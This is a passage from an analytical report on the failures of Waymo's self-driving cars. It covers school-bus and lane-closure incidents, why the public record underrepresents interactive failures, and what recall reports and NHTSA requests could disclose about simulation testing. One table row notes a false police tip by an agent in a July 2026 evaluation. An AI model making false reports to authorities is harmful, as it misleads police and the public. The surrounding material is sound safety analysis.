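| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Lane closures | Waymo cars and perhaps other traffic | Unknown | Not described |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | None | Car and Highway Patrol | The patrol slowed traffic, the car tried to pass, and the patrol blocked it | Not described |
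| Hand signals, recalled in November 2026 | None | Car and officer | Likely, over several gestures | Not described |
| False police tip, July 2026 | None | Agent and police | Very little | The failure happened in an evaluation |

Six of the nine rows include a static element, while only the Austin event and the traffic break clearly include a mutual response. These cases show that simulation has not yet taken care of static rarity. Being able to generate a flood doesn't mean that the right decision has been tested at every kind of flooded road.

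The table is much weaker evidence about which kind of failure is more common. One more detail, such as whether another car was pushing into the closed lane, could change several rows. Also, some rows cover a single event and others cover several.

### Failures nobody records

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. The Austin bus had cameras on its stop arms to record drivers who pass illegally, but few streets have a camera that would record a standoff between two cars over who goes first. NHTSA's first investigation of the school-bus problem began with media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A hesitation that ends after 20 seconds leads to no citation and is unlikely to make the news.

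Recalls have a similar bias because they usually describe a defect that one car can have, such as failing to stop for water. They are less suited to failures that arise from interactions among a fleet, its help desk and the surrounding drivers. The record therefore probably underrepresents interactive failures, though by an unknown amount.

The lack of data on how often the cars encountered each situation is just as serious, because a failure rate can't be calculated without it. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects investigations, cited 19 documented incidents from the Austin school district in a message to Waymo. If the cars had encountered 1,000 stopped school buses there, the failure rate would be 1.9%. With 100,000 buses, it would be 0.019%. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A similar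 count for lane closures would be just as useful.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires a failure rate for each. Waymo told Axios that it believed the November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The January event makes this plausible, since five other drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. But investigators selected that event because a Waymo car failed in it, so it can't show how often Waymo's cars or human drivers fail.

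Even complete incident counts would not show how well simulation found faults, because they leave out failures that engineers found and corrected before release. Suppose a car's software starts with 1,000 static faults and 20 interactive ones. If simulation catches 99% of the static faults and half of the interactive ones, ten of each remain. The two kinds then look equally common on the road, although simulation was far better at finding the static ones.

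The same NHTSA request asked Waymo for all simulations related to the school-bus incidents, including dates, measures and findings. Recall reports could routinely state whether the company had run a matching scenario before the release, how the simulated parties behaved, and whether the car passed. Readers could then tell whether the failure calls for a new scenario, because nobody had simulated it, or a better simulator, because the car had passed in simulation.
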